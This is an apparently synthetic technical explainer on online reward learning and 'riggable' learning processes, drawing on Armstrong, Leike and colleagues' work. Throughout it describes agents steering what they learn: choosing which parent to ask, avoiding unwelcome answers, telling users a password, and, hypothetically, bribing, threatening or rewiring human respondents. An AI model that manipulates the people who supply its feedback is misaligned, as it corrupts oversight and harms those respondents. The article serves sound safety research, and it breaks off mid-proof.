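# How agents that learn their reward while acting can gain by steering what they learn

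## Learning a reward function while acting on it

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, a reward function scores the results, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour that scores well. Writing a reward function by hand is hard because agents keep finding ways to score that the designer didn't anticipate. Many researchers therefore have the system learn the reward function from evidence about what people want. The method is called inverse reinforcement learning when the evidence is a person's behaviour, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when it is people's choices between alternative outputs. Developers use RLHF to fit language models to their users' preferences.

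Usually an agent learns its reward function first and acts on it afterwards. An online value learner keeps learning its reward function while acting to maximise whatever it has learned so far. Because its actions affect the evidence it learns from, it can score higher either by doing better on the reward function it has learned or by steering the learning towards one that is easier to satisfy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) develops a formal theory of when an agent has an incentive to steer its learning, and finds that this incentive can lead the agent to refuse to learn at all, or to "learn" things it already knows.

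### Two-stage and online learning

RLHF can be done offline or online, and *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compares the two. In the offline version, the starting language model writes pairs of responses, a rater picks the better of each pair, and the developers fit a reward model to all the choices. They then train the language model against this reward model, which no longer changes. The online version alternates between training the two models. After every batch of 64 prompts, the algorithm slightly adjusts the reward model and then the language model, and the adjusted language model writes the next pairs. An intermediate, periodic version retrains both models from their starting points every 400 batches. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar online loop, in which the dataset of comparisons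 grows each round and always includes answers from the current policy.

In the offline case, the fitted model has no influence on the data because the log is complete before the fitting starts, as Kang (2026) notes in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*. A language model trained in the second stage may well find faults in the reward model and exploit them, but it cannot change what the raters said. In the online case, the agent's current actions affect the human's next answers. If the agent is also optimising for the reward it will earn after those answers arrive, it has an incentive to steer them.

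Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) lists ways a capable agent that learns by asking questions might steer what it learns. It could choose whom to ask, or wait until the respondent is tired. It could word a question ambiguously or build a hypothetical case that tends to produce the answer it wants. At the extreme, it could bribe or threaten the respondent, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues mention a smaller case, in which a program asks a user for a secret password and gains indirectly when the user enters the right one. This gives the program a reason to tell the user the password.

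Developers still have good reasons to want online learning. Asghari and colleagues' online algorithm matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000 simulated human choices while using fewer than 20,000, and they extrapolate that a million choices online would match a billion offline. The choices came from a fixed reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, so no response could have changed the rater's preferences, and the result measures only efficiency.

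Learning a reward online does not by itself give an agent an incentive to steer what it learns. In the online RLHF that Kang analyses, each training step maximises the currently fitted reward, minus a penalty for departing from a reference model. The language model's outputs affect its later reward, but no term in this objective credits a response for making the next round's reward model give higher scores. An agent has an incentive to steer only if its planning or training covers both the learning and the scoring that follows.

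### Scoring the future by later values

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent whose planning covers both its actions and what it would learn from them. Dewey worried that a reinforcement learner only ever aims to maximise expected reward, which doesn't match what people want. The proposed agent, called a value learner, instead learns and maximises a utility function that it does not know at the start, provided its designers specify what counts as evidence about that function. (Utility functions play the same part here as reward functions.) The agent gives each candidate utility function a probability that depends on its history of actions and observations. To choose an action, it considers the histories that might follow and scores each one using the candidates, weighted by the probabilities they would have *at the end of that history*.

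The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains why the agent should use its later probabilities rather than its current ones, with the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich. The drone does not know whether the customer is at home or at work, and can find out for a small penalty. Its current utility function is evenly split and rates both destinations equally, so finding out looks like a waste. Finding out looks worthwhile only if the drone scores the trip by the utility function it will have afterwards.

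Armstrong gave a numerical example of the same mistake, based on an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent is evenly split between valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which of the two is right to value. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it scores at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks but scores the outcomes by its split values, half the time it bakes a cake worth 0.5 and half the time it causes deaths worth 1.5, for an average of 1, so it never asks. If it instead scores each outcome by the values it would hold after hearing the answer, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, which is more than 1.5, so it asks.

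This repair makes the agent willing to learn, but it also makes the agent care what it learns. Suppose it has worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking now yields 1 and not asking still yields 1.5, so the agent prefers not to ask. Armstrong attributed this to a difference between learning values and learning facts. An agent that is learning values already has some, and these affect how willing it is to adopt new ones.

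According to *Value learners & wireheading*, Dewey noted that an agent cannot deliberately raise the probability of a utility function it favours if the probabilities over utility functions are well-behaved. This safeguard depends heavily on that condition, particularly when people supply the evidence. The post suggests imagining a magic button that rewrites human brains and checking whether the agent would expect to gain by pressing it. If it would, the design has a problem, even if the agent's only job is to flag pictures of the digit 9.

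### The setting in symbols

The 2020 paper formalizes this. At each step the agent takes an action $a$ from a finite set and receives an observation $o$ from another finite set. After $m$ steps its history is $h_m = a_1o_1a_2o_2\dots a_mo_m$. Every run lasts $n$ steps, and $h_n$ is called a complete history. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action, given the history so far. An environment $\mu$ gives the probability of each observation, given the history so far and the action just taken. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in. It starts with a prior $\xi$, its initial probability for each candidate environment, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation.

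A reward function $R$ gives a number to each complete history. (Reinforcement learning more often hands out reward step by step; the results carry over, and whole histories make them easier to see.) A learning process $\rho$ is a rule that gives, for each complete history, a probability to each candidate reward function:

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

This definition is broad enough to include both careful Bayesian inference and a rule under which the agent adopts whatever the last person it spoke to recommended. It does not require that a true reward function exist for the agent to discover, or that the history contain good evidence about it. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the agent knows $\rho$, so it can predict what it would end up wanting after any given history.

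The agent picks the policy with the highest value. From the start of the run, that value is

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n).$$

Read from the right, the formula starts with the number $R(h_n)$ that each candidate reward function gives to a complete history. It averages these numbers, weighting each by the candidate's probability at the end of that history. It then multiplies the average by the history's probability under the policy and sums over all histories. The history's probability is the chance that the policy picks each action in turn, times the chance that the environment returns each observation.

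The policy $\pi$ appears only in $P(h_n \mid \pi, \xi)$, where it affects how likely each history is. The history also appears in $R(h_n)$, its score, and in $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$, the probability of each reward function given that history. An ordinary reinforcement learner can raise its value only by bringing about histories that its reward function scores highly. An online value learner can also raise its value by bringing about histories after which reward functions that give high scores are probable.

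The inner sum can be folded into a single function,

$$R^{\rho}(h_n) = \sum_{R} P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n),$$

and the agent then looks like an ordinary maximiser of the fixed reward function $R^{\rho}$. This has an uncomfortable implication. An agent that steers its own learning isn't malfunctioning or reasoning badly: it is maximising exactly what its designers set it to maximise. Nor does inspecting $R^{\rho}$ help much, because, as the paper points out, one cannot tell from $R^{\rho}$ alone whether the learning process behind it is open to steering. The fault, where there is one, lies in $\rho$, so the theory concentrates on that.

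### A child asks its parents

In Armstrong and colleagues' running example, a child choosing between two careers asks one parent for advice. The run has a single step ($n = 1$), and the actions are $M$, asking the mother, and $F$, asking the father. The answer is either $B$ for banker or $D$ for doctor, so there are four complete histories: $MB$, $MD$, $FB$ and $FD$.

In this learning process, the answer from whichever parent the child asks determines the child's reward function. After "banker" the child has the banker reward function $R_B$ with probability 1, and after "doctor" it has the doctor reward function $R_D$ with probability 1. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so $R_B$ gives every history 10 and $R_D$ gives every history 1.

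There are four possible environments, one for each pair of answers the parents might have ready. In $\mu_{BD}$, for instance, the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. The child's score in each environment is as follows.

| Environment | Child asks the mother | Child asks the father |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu_{BB}$ | banker, 10 | banker, 10 |
| $\mu_{BD}$ | banker, 10 | doctor, 1 |
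| $\mu_{DB}$ | doctor, 1 | banker, 10 |
| $\mu_{DD}$ | doctor, 1 | doctor, 1 |

The flat scores of 10 and 1 isolate the gain from steering what the child learns. Each reward function gives the same score to every history, so the child's actions cannot change its score under either function. They can only affect which function it ends up with. If the child thinks the mother will say banker with probability $p$, asking her is worth $10p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 9p$. The same formula with the father's probability gives the value of asking him, so the child does best to ask whichever parent is more likely to say banker.

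This sum doesn't depend on which parent is the better judge of careers, because the learning process turns a parent's answer directly into a goal. It doesn't treat the answer as evidence about anything else, such as which career would suit the child. How far the child can exploit this depends on its prior. If it is sure that the parents agree, it has no reason to prefer asking one over the other. If it knows what each parent will say, and they disagree, it can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask, and the learning process is then *riggable*.

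### Observers and bad proxies

An agent that only watches a person cannot steer what it learns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a predictor that tries to infer the reward function behind a learner's actions, where the learner may be a human still finding out how to act well. The learner never sees the predictor's estimates, so they cannot change the actions the predictor observes, and the predictor does well only by being accurate.

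Even a predictor with no interests of its own can struggle to infer a learner's rewards accurately, because the evidence reveals only so much. One kind of learner the paper considers has vanishing regret, meaning that its average shortfall against the best policy in hindsight shrinks towards zero. In the simplest setting, the predictor can stay close to the best action by guessing that the learner's previous action was best. But for any method of predicting the actual reward values, there is some learner of this kind on which the total error keeps growing in proportion to time. The paper's motivating example, a system that suggests films to someone who is still discovering their own taste, fits the model less neatly. Once its suggestions influence what the person watches, the system is no longer only observing, and if its objective also rewards it for satisfying the taste it infers, steering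 becomes possible.

Steering also differs from the better-known problem of a badly written reward function. Designers usually begin with a proxy, a simple reward function that seems close to what they want, and then discover that the agent has found some easy behaviour that scores well without doing what they wanted. In the notation above, a fixed proxy is a learning process that gives probability 1 to the same $R$ after every history. The agent has nothing to steer, but it can still do a lot of damage by maximising $R$.

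The two problems are connected because a common remedy for bad proxies is to have a human correct the reward function as the agent discovers exploits. Armstrong and colleagues count this as a strength of learning from human feedback. But if the agent is maximising the reward function while the corrections come in, it has an incentive to influence them, and to influence the stored reward model if it can access it. Writing better candidate reward functions wouldn't remove that incentive. Even if $R_B$ and $R_D$ each perfectly described success in its career, the child would still ask whichever parent is more likely to say "banker".

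## Riggable learning: when choosing the evidence chooses the goal

An agent that learns its reward function can steer what it learns only if the outcome depends on its policy. Armstrong and colleagues test for this by calculating the average reward function the agent would learn under each policy and checking whether all the averages are the same.

### The expected reward function

After a complete history $h_n$, the learning process may leave the agent divided between several candidates. Averaging the candidates by their probabilities gives

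$$e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R,$$

which is itself a reward function. If the child ends the run evenly split, for example, $e_\rho(h_n)$ is $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$, a function that gives every history the average of its banker score and its doctor score.

The agent doesn't know in advance which history will occur, but its policy and prior give each one a probability. From a partial history $h_m$, the expected reward function is therefore

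$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n).$$

A learning process is *unriggable* for the prior $\xi$ if, from every partial history, this expression is the same for all policies, and *riggable* otherwise. In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested interpreting the condition in terms of clinical trials. The policy is the treatment, the learned reward function is the outcome, and in an unriggable process the average treatment effect is zero.

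Suppose the child is certain that its mother will say banker and its father will say doctor. If it asks the mother, the only possible history is $MB$ and the expected reward function is $R_B$. If it asks the father, the only possible history is $FD$ and the expected reward function is $R_D$. The process is riggable because the expected reward function depends on which parent the child asks.

The process can be riggable even when the parents' answers are uncertain. Suppose the mother says banker with probability $p$ and the father says banker with probability $q$. Asking the mother gives an expected reward function of $pR_B + (1-p)R_D$, and asking the father gives $qR_B + (1-q)R_D$. These are equal only if $p = q$. With $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.5$, the process is riggable, and the child gains $9(p - q) = 0.9$ by asking the mother.

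More knowledge can therefore give an agent the ability to steer what it learns. A child with no idea what either parent thinks has $p = q$ and cannot steer, but it can after overhearing them talk. This is why the definition covers partial histories as well as the start of the run.

### Paying to steer

In the example so far, steering does not lower the child's reward under either reward function. Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1, under both functions, for asking the mother.

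| Child's action | Score by $R_B$ | Score by $R_D$ | Reward function learned | Value to the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | $R_B$ | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | $R_D$ | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 according to both the banker and the doctor reward functions. The child still asks the mother, because that earns it 9 and asking the father earns it only 1. It would still ask her if the penalty for asking her were anything below 9.

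The paper's term for this is *sacrificing reward with certainty*. One policy sacrifices reward with certainty to another if, according to every candidate reward function, its best possible outcome is worse than the other policy's worst possible outcome. This is a stronger criticism than saying that the agent took a bad gamble or served the wrong goal, because whichever career is right for the child, the agent has done worse than it could have, and it could have known this beforehand.

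### When an agent is safe from sacrifice

The paper's Proposition 6 is a reassurance about unriggable processes: an agent that follows the best policy for one never sacrifices reward with certainty.

The reasoning is simplest with two candidates. Suppose the agent follows $\pi^*$, although another policy $\pi$ is certain to do better by both. For each candidate $R$, pick a threshold $g(R)$ that lies above anything $\pi^*$ could score and below anything $\pi$ could score. Because the process is unriggable, each candidate's average final probability, $w(R)$, is the same under both policies. Every score that goes into the value of $\pi^*$ is below its threshold, and every score that goes into the value of $\pi$ is above it, so

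$$V(\pi^*) < \sum_R w(R)\, g(R) < V(\pi).$$

So $\pi^*$ wasn't the best policy after all. The argument fails at the second step in the penalised example. The probability of $R_B$ is 1 if the child asks the mother and 0 if it asks the father, so there is no common $w$.

With more candidates, the proposition needs a condition that the paper doesn't state. Unriggability fixes the *average* reward function, and two different sets of candidates can have the same average. The published proof extends the thresholds to mixtures of candidates by averaging the thresholds. This fails if two different mixtures are the same function but have different thresholds.

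In a small example, an agent takes action $x$ or $y$ and then sees the result of a fair coin flip. It learns a different reward function in each of the four possible histories, and the bold numbers mark which one.

| Candidate | $x$, heads | $x$, tails | $y$, heads | $y$, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ | **9** | −9 | 10 | 10 |
| $R_2$ | −9 | **9** | 10 | 10 |
| $R_3$ | 0 | 0 | **1** | 19 |
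| $R_4$ | 0 | 0 | 19 | **1** |

After $x$ the agent learns $R_1$ or $R_2$, and after $y$ it learns $R_3$ or $R_4$. Both pairs average to the same function, which gives 0 to the histories with $x$ and 10 to those with $y$, so the process is unriggable by the paper's definition. Every row is better under $y$ than under $x$, however the coin lands. But the agent values $x$ at 9 and $y$ at 1, so it takes $x$ and sacrifices reward with certainty.

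The proposition does hold if different mixtures of the candidates are always different functions. Unriggability then fixes the probability of each candidate as well as their average, and the argument above works. Two distinct candidates always meet this condition, so the proposition holds in all the examples with the child.

### Every riggable process can lead to sacrifice

Theorem 7 connects riggability and sacrifice more tightly. A learning process is riggable exactly when some affine relabelling makes the optimal agent sacrifice reward with certainty. A *relabelling* replaces each reward function $R$ with another, $\sigma(R)$, so that any probability the learning process gave to $R$ goes to $\sigma(R)$ instead. The rest of the process stays the same. A relabelling is affine if it preserves mixtures, so an even mixture of $R$ and $R'$ becomes an even mixture of $\sigma(R)$ and $\sigma(R')$.

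To prove that a riggable process always has such a relabelling, Armstrong and colleagues build one.

1. They take the longest partial history $h_m$ from which the agent can still steer. Two actions there, $a$ and $a'$, lead to different expected reward functions, $R_1$ after $a$ and $R_2$ after $a'$. Nothing the agent does later can change these averages.
2. They require every relabelled reward function to have the same simple shape. It pays some number $z$ if the agent takes $a$ at $h_m$, pays $z + 1$ if it takes $a'$, and pays 0 for everything else. By every one of these functions, then, $a'$ is better than $a$ by exactly 1.
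3. They choose the relabelling so that $z = 1$ for $R_1$ and $z = -1$ for $R_2$.

An agent that takes $a$ learns, on average, the function with $z = 1$, which gives a reward of 1 for taking $a$. An agent that takes $a'$ learns the function with $z = -1$, which gives a reward of $-1 + 1 = 0$ for taking $a'$. The agent takes $a$ because its action affects which function it learns, even though every relabelled function gives a reward 1 higher for $a'$ than for $a$.

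In the child example, suppose again that the mother is certain to say banker and the father doctor, and let $a$ be asking the mother. The relabelled $R_B$ gives 1 for asking the mother and 2 for asking the father, and the relabelled $R_D$ gives −1 and 0. Both relabelled rewards are higher for asking the father, but the child gets 0 if it asks him and 1 if it asks the mother.

The paper's presentation is inconsistent here. It defines a relabelling as injective, meaning that two different reward functions never become the same one, but the construction generally isn't injective. Each relabelled function is fixed by the single number $z$, so together they form a line. If the child has a third possible career, and the three reward functions don't lie on a line, their mixtures fill a triangle. Any affine map from a triangle to a line sends some different points to the same place.

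The theorem still holds, because one can replace $\sigma(R)$ with $\sigma(R) + \varepsilon R$ for a tiny $\varepsilon$, and almost any $\varepsilon$ makes the map injective. The margins by which $a$ beats its rivals, and by which $a'$ beats $a$ under every relabelled function, don't depend on $\varepsilon$, so a small enough change cannot reverse either comparison. The other half of the theorem, that an unriggable process has no such relabelling, relies on Proposition 6 and needs the same extra condition.

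The theorem guarantees only that some reward functions would lead a riggable agent to sacrifice reward, and the ones in the proof are artificial. Not every riggable agent makes such a sacrifice. The child in the version without a penalty is riggable but gives up nothing by either reward function. Still, if a learning process is riggable, we can't prove it safe by looking only at how evidence shifts the agent's probabilities. Someone also has to check the numbers in the agent's reward functions, because they determine whether it hurts itself by every standard.

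### Pointless questions and unasked ones

Armstrong and colleagues also tested these incentives in a gridworld, a board four squares wide and three high on which an agent moves one square at a time. The father stands one square west of the agent's starting square and the mother two squares east of it. Money lies directly north of the start and a stethoscope directly south. The run ends when the agent reaches either object or walks into a wall.

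$R_B$ gives 10 for reaching the money, and $R_D$ gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope. Both subtract 0.1 for each turn. The first parent the agent visits determines its reward function. If it visits neither parent, it stays evenly split between the two reward functions.

The agent learned its policy by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates by trial and error how much each action is worth in each situation. There were 36 situations, each combining one of the twelve squares with one of three states of belief (banker, doctor or evenly split). Each episode lasted at most ten steps, the exploration rate was 0.1, and the researchers ran the whole procedure 1,000 times for each set-up. For comparison, they trained a second agent that took the mother's word as correct whether or not the agent had heard it.

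The process is riggable in two of the set-ups. In the first, the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor". In the second, both always say "doctor". The rules of the game determine the value of each route.

| Route | Score by $R_B$ | Score by $R_D$ | Agent's own value, parents disagree | Agent's own value, both say doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the money | 9.9 | −0.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
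| Straight to the stethoscope | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ask the mother, then the money | 9.5 | −0.5 | **9.5** | −0.5 |
| Ask the father, then the stethoscope | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | **0.7** |

When the parents disagree, the agent learns to walk to the mother, hear "banker", walk back and take the money. This takes five turns and earns 9.5, while the comparison agent goes straight to the money and earns 9.9. The agent gets no new information by asking, because the mother always gives the same answer. But the learning process gives $R_B$ probability 1 only if the history contains her answer, even when the agent can predict it. Going straight to the money would have earned more under both reward functions (9.9 against 9.5, and −0.1 against −0.5), so the agent sacrifices reward with certainty, this time without a specially added penalty.

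When both parents say doctor, the agent asks neither. Asking either one would teach it the doctor reward function, $R_D$, and it could then earn at most 0.7. If it doesn't ask, it stays evenly split between the two reward functions and the money still counts for half of its 10 points, so it goes straight north and expects $0.5 \times 10 - 0.1 = 4.9$. Judged by $R_D$, it gets −0.1, while the comparison agent goes south and gets 0.9.

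The second case is riggable even though the parents agree. In the one-step example, a child whose parents agree gains nothing by choosing between them, because it has to ask one of them and both would give the same answer. In the gridworld, the agent can avoid asking either parent, and it exploits the rule that it then stays evenly split. Although this default looks like a neutral statement of ignorance, it gives the agent a better reward function than the truth would.

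The experiment is small enough that the best routes can be worked out by hand from the table, but the Q-learning runs show that an ordinary algorithm finds them too. Maximising the learned reward led the agent to ask a question with a known answer and to avoid an unwelcome one, though nobody programmed either behaviour. The paper also includes two priors under which the process is not riggable.

### A robot with two levers

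An earlier example, from Armstrong's *Reward function learning: the value function* (2018), shows how riggable learning relates to ordinary Bayesian learning. A domestic robot starts out unsure whether its job is cooking or washing. Two uncooked pizzas are one square north of it, and a splatter of mud is one square south. The cooking reward function gives 1 for cooking both pizzas, the washing reward function gives 0.5 for cleaning the mud, and both subtract 0.05 for each turn the robot is active. A lever one square to the west sets the robot's reward function to washing, and a lever two squares to the east sets it to cooking. Until the robot pushes one of them, it considers the two reward functions equally likely.

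The best policy for this robot is to cook the pizzas, go back, walk east to the cooking lever and then switch itself off. That takes four active turns and earns $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. If it cooked and then stopped, it would stay evenly split between the two reward functions and value the result at $0.5 - 0.05 = 0.45$. Yet stopping right after cooking is better under both reward functions, scoring 0.95 rather than 0.8 under the cooking one and −0.05 rather than −0.2 under the washing one. The walk to the lever only makes the earlier cooking count for more. The sequel, *Reward function learning: the learning process* (2018), describes such actions as attempts to "justify" what the agent has already done.

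This also complicates training, because Q-learning updates its estimates as each reward comes in, but the robot's reward for cooking depends on which lever it pushes later. Armstrong concludes that an agent with a process like this has to judge whole episodes at once. The gridworld avoids this problem because the agent collects its money or stethoscope on the last turn, when its reward function can no longer change.

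Scoring each turn with the reward function the robot has at that moment makes the problem worse. The robot's best plan is then to push the cooking lever, cook, push the washing lever and wash. It gets the full reward for both jobs by switching its reward function between them, earning 1.5 minus 0.05 for each of nine turns, or 1.05.

The levers aren't evidence about anything, and Armstrong uses Bayes' rule to explain what they lack. A Bayesian's current probability for a hypothesis equals the average of the probabilities it expects to have later, so an agent that expects to be more confident tomorrow should be more confident now. The robot violates this rule. It plans to push the cooking lever, so it is sure to end up with the cooking reward function, yet it gives that function a probability of only one half until then.

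Armstrong considers fixing this by letting the probabilities depend on the robot's policy as well as its history. A robot whose policy leads to the cooking lever would then give the cooking reward function a probability of 1 from the start. Its beliefs would obey Bayes' rule, but they would depend on what it has decided to do. The fix would not change the robot's behaviour, because the value it maximises depends only on the probabilities at the end of each complete history. As long as the levers determine the final reward function, no assignment of earlier probabilities can be both Bayesian and independent of policy. In 2018, Armstrong defined an unriggable process as one that has both properties.

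The 2020 definition is much the same. If a process is unriggable, the agent's expected reward function after the next observation equals its current expected reward function, whatever action it takes next. This principle is called conservation of expected evidence. It came up when a reader of the 2018 posts suggested that an AI could safely ask people questions if it never expected any series of questions to shift its beliefs on average. Armstrong replied that this was exactly what "unriggable" meant.

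A system can have a prior and an update rule and still violate the principle. Armstrong's counterexample is a system that starts at 50-50 between cake and death and updates on whatever the programmer says. Although this resembles Bayesian learning, a system that can influence what the programmer says can expect its beliefs to move in a direction it chooses.

### Telling the user the password

A small change can make a process riggable, as the password example from the previous section shows. In the original version, from *Rigging is a form of wireheading* (2018), a bot runs a forum with some secret areas. It earns reward for letting in users who have a right to be there, which it checks by asking for the password "Fidelio".

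At first the bot can only check what users type. Then its designers let it send users a fixed message asking for the password. The process is still unriggable, because the message doesn't affect whether a user knows the password. Once the designers let the bot send any message, its best policy is to tell every user the password and then let them all in.

All three versions have the same reward and password check, and differ only in the range of messages. In the third version, what was a fact about the user is now a result of the bot's own actions. Armstrong therefore classes rigging as a form of wireheading, in which an agent interferes with the source of its reward instead of doing the task the reward was for.

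Knowing a password worked well enough as a proxy for being authorised with the first two bots. A reader objected that it is a poor proxy, which is true of the third bot. Whether a measure is good depends partly on what the agent can do to it, so a designer who gives the agent new abilities has to check the learning process again.

Armstrong and colleagues expect riggable processes to be common, writing that a process which lets humans modify it during the run "will almost certainly be riggable". They don't prove this, and the strength of the incentive to rig could vary a great deal. In the example with $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.5$, it is 0.9, compared with 9 when the child is certain. In *Reward function learning: the learning process*, Armstrong suggests that designers might accept a little rigging in return for other good qualities, and that ways to measure and limit rigging would be worth researching.

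### Is the agent just maximising a different reward?

A sceptic could reply that nothing has gone wrong in any of these cases. If the agent's reward function is really the composite $R^\rho$, which includes the learning process in the scoring, then the agent is acting well when it gets the mother's answer or pushes the lever.

Armstrong grants much of this in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* (2020). An agent that gets a person to say "death" because death is easier to produce than cake is a poor learner, but it is good at maximising the function "cakes if the person says cake, deaths if the person says death". Functions of that form are sometimes reasonable. A medical AI might know that an operation would help a patient but need the patient's consent to perform it. We would want the AI to value the operation if the patient agrees, and to try to persuade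 the patient. People's own wants often work this way too, since most of us value food when we are hungry but not when we are full. Banning composite reward functions therefore wouldn't solve the problem. Rohin Shah, whose comment prompted the post, agreed that any behaviour maximises some reward function if the function is complicated enough.

The penalised version of the child's choice supports part of the sceptic's case. Its composite function gives 9 to $MB$, 0 to $MD$, 10 to $FB$ and 1 to $FD$. A designer could write down those values as a single fixed reward function. An agent with that function would ask the mother, just as the child does, but it would have nothing to learn and so nothing to rig. It wouldn't be sacrificing anything either, because the only reward function to judge it by ranks $MB$ above $FD$.

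The two agents share a composite function and behave identically in every environment, but only the child is rigging its learning process. They differ in how the composite breaks down into candidate reward functions and the rule for choosing between them.

This answers the sceptic only if the breakdown matters to the designers. It does in the child's case, because $R_B$ and $R_D$ are rival accounts of what the child should pursue, and the parent's answer was supposed to help it find out which is right. An action that is worse by both accounts is therefore a real loss, even if we call the composite "the reward function". There would be no loss if the designers had wanted the child to collect the word "banker" for its own sake.

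Consent falls between the two. A patient's "yes" is partly evidence that the operation is a good idea and partly what makes it permissible, so the designers want the AI to have some influence over the answer. They want it to explain the operation but not to wear the patient down, yet both can produce the same "yes" and the same score. A test for riggability can detect the AI's influence on the answer, but it can't distinguish explanation from pressure. Armstrong notes that the underlying difficulty is defining which ways of convincing someone are acceptable and what counts as genuine consent.

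## Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning, and the gap between them

A child who thinks both parents are equally likely to say banker cannot expect to make that answer more likely by choosing whom to ask. But if the mother actually favours banking and the father favours medicine, the child's choice of parent decides its career. The child can't exploit this only because it doesn't know which parent favours which career. Unriggability allows such influence, so Armstrong and colleagues define a stricter property, uninfluenceability, which requires the environment alone to determine what the agent should want.

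### Learning a fact about the environment

To take the agent's actions out of the picture, the paper introduces a second rule, $\eta$, which gives each reward function a probability in each environment rather than after each history:

$$P(R \mid \eta, \mu).$$

The agent's history tells it how probable each environment is, and it averages what $\eta$ gives for them, using those probabilities as weights. A learning process $\rho$ is *uninfluenceable* for $\xi$ if there is some $\eta$ for which this average always matches $\rho$:

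$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi) \quad \text{for every } R \text{ and } h_n.$$

If no such $\eta$ exists, the process is influenceable. In an uninfluenceable process, the agent's uncertainty about its goal comes entirely from uncertainty about its environment. Its actions affect how much it learns about the goal but don't change the goal itself.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the proof takes a few lines. From a partial history $h_m$, the probability that the agent expects to give $R$ at the end of the run, if it follows policy $\pi$, is

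$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi) \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$$

$$= \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu) \left[\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)\right]$$

$$= \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_m, \xi).$$

The first step only changes the order of the sums. The bracket is the average probability the agent will give to $\mu$ at the end. For a Bayesian agent, this equals the probability it gives to $\mu$ now, whatever it plans to do in between. The last line doesn't contain $\pi$, so the policy cannot change the expected result.

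This is slightly stronger than unriggability, because it fixes the expected probability of each candidate as well as the average reward function. An agent with an uninfluenceable process therefore never sacrifices reward with certainty, even without the extra condition that Proposition 6 requires for unriggable processes.

### What the martingale property allows

An unriggable process obeys conservation of expected evidence. If $e_\rho(h_m)$ is the expected reward function at a partial history, then for every action $a$ that the agent might take next,

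$$e_\rho(h_m) = \sum_o P(o \mid h_m a, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_m a o).$$

A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game. No betting strategy changes the expected amount, but a bold strategy makes the actual amount vary more than a cautious one does.

An agent can affect the swings in its reward function in the same way. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a 2020 post introducing the paper, gives the example of a coin that has landed out of sight. The AI should follow one reward function if the coin landed heads and another if it landed tails. If the AI looks, it becomes certain of one or the other, with even odds; otherwise it stays evenly split between them. The average reward function is the same either way, but the AI chooses whether to end up certain.

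An agent benefits from being certain of its goal because it can then concentrate on it. In the gridworld, an agent that asks nobody has an expected reward of 4.9 if it goes straight to the money. If it could first find out which career is right, it could go to the right object each time.

The martingale property doesn't restrict where the certainty comes from. Suppose a coin lay on the father's square instead, and the learning process made the agent a banker if it tossed heads and a doctor if it tossed tails. Tossing the coin and then fetching the matching object takes three turns and earns 9.7 or 0.7 with equal probability. The average is 5.2, so the agent gains 0.3 by tossing. The toss leaves the average reward function unchanged, as unriggability requires, but the agent learns nothing from it about which career is right.

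Armstrong had raised this problem in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (2016). The principle in the title is conservation of expected evidence applied to utility functions. (Ryan Carey commented that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius had already described roughly the same principle as Weak Desire Reflection.) If the agent learns from people's answers, the principle allows it to ask them casually or emphatically. It also allows the agent to build a robot that randomly rewires people to answer one way or the other, because random rewiring favours neither answer. An agent in a hurry might prefer this to waiting for people to make up their minds.

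### Parents who agree and parents who might not

Whether the child's learning process is uninfluenceable depends on the child's prior.

Suppose first that the child gives probability ½ to $\mu_{BB}$ and ½ to $\mu_{DD}$, so it is sure that its parents agree. Let $\eta$ assign $R_B$ to $\mu_{BB}$ and $R_D$ to $\mu_{DD}$. If the child asks its mother and hears "banker", only $\mu_{BB}$ remains possible, so $R_B$ gets probability 1, as it does under the learning process. The other three histories work the same way, so the process is uninfluenceable. The parents' shared opinion is a fact that the child can discover by asking either of them.

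Now suppose the child gives probability ¼ to each of the four environments, so one parent's answer tells it nothing about the other's. Asking either parent gives an expected reward function of $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$, so the process is still unriggable. But a short proof by contradiction shows that it is no longer uninfluenceable.

Suppose that a suitable $\eta$ exists. After the history $MB$, the environment is equally likely to be $\mu_{BB}$ or $\mu_{BD}$, and the child is certain of $R_B$. So

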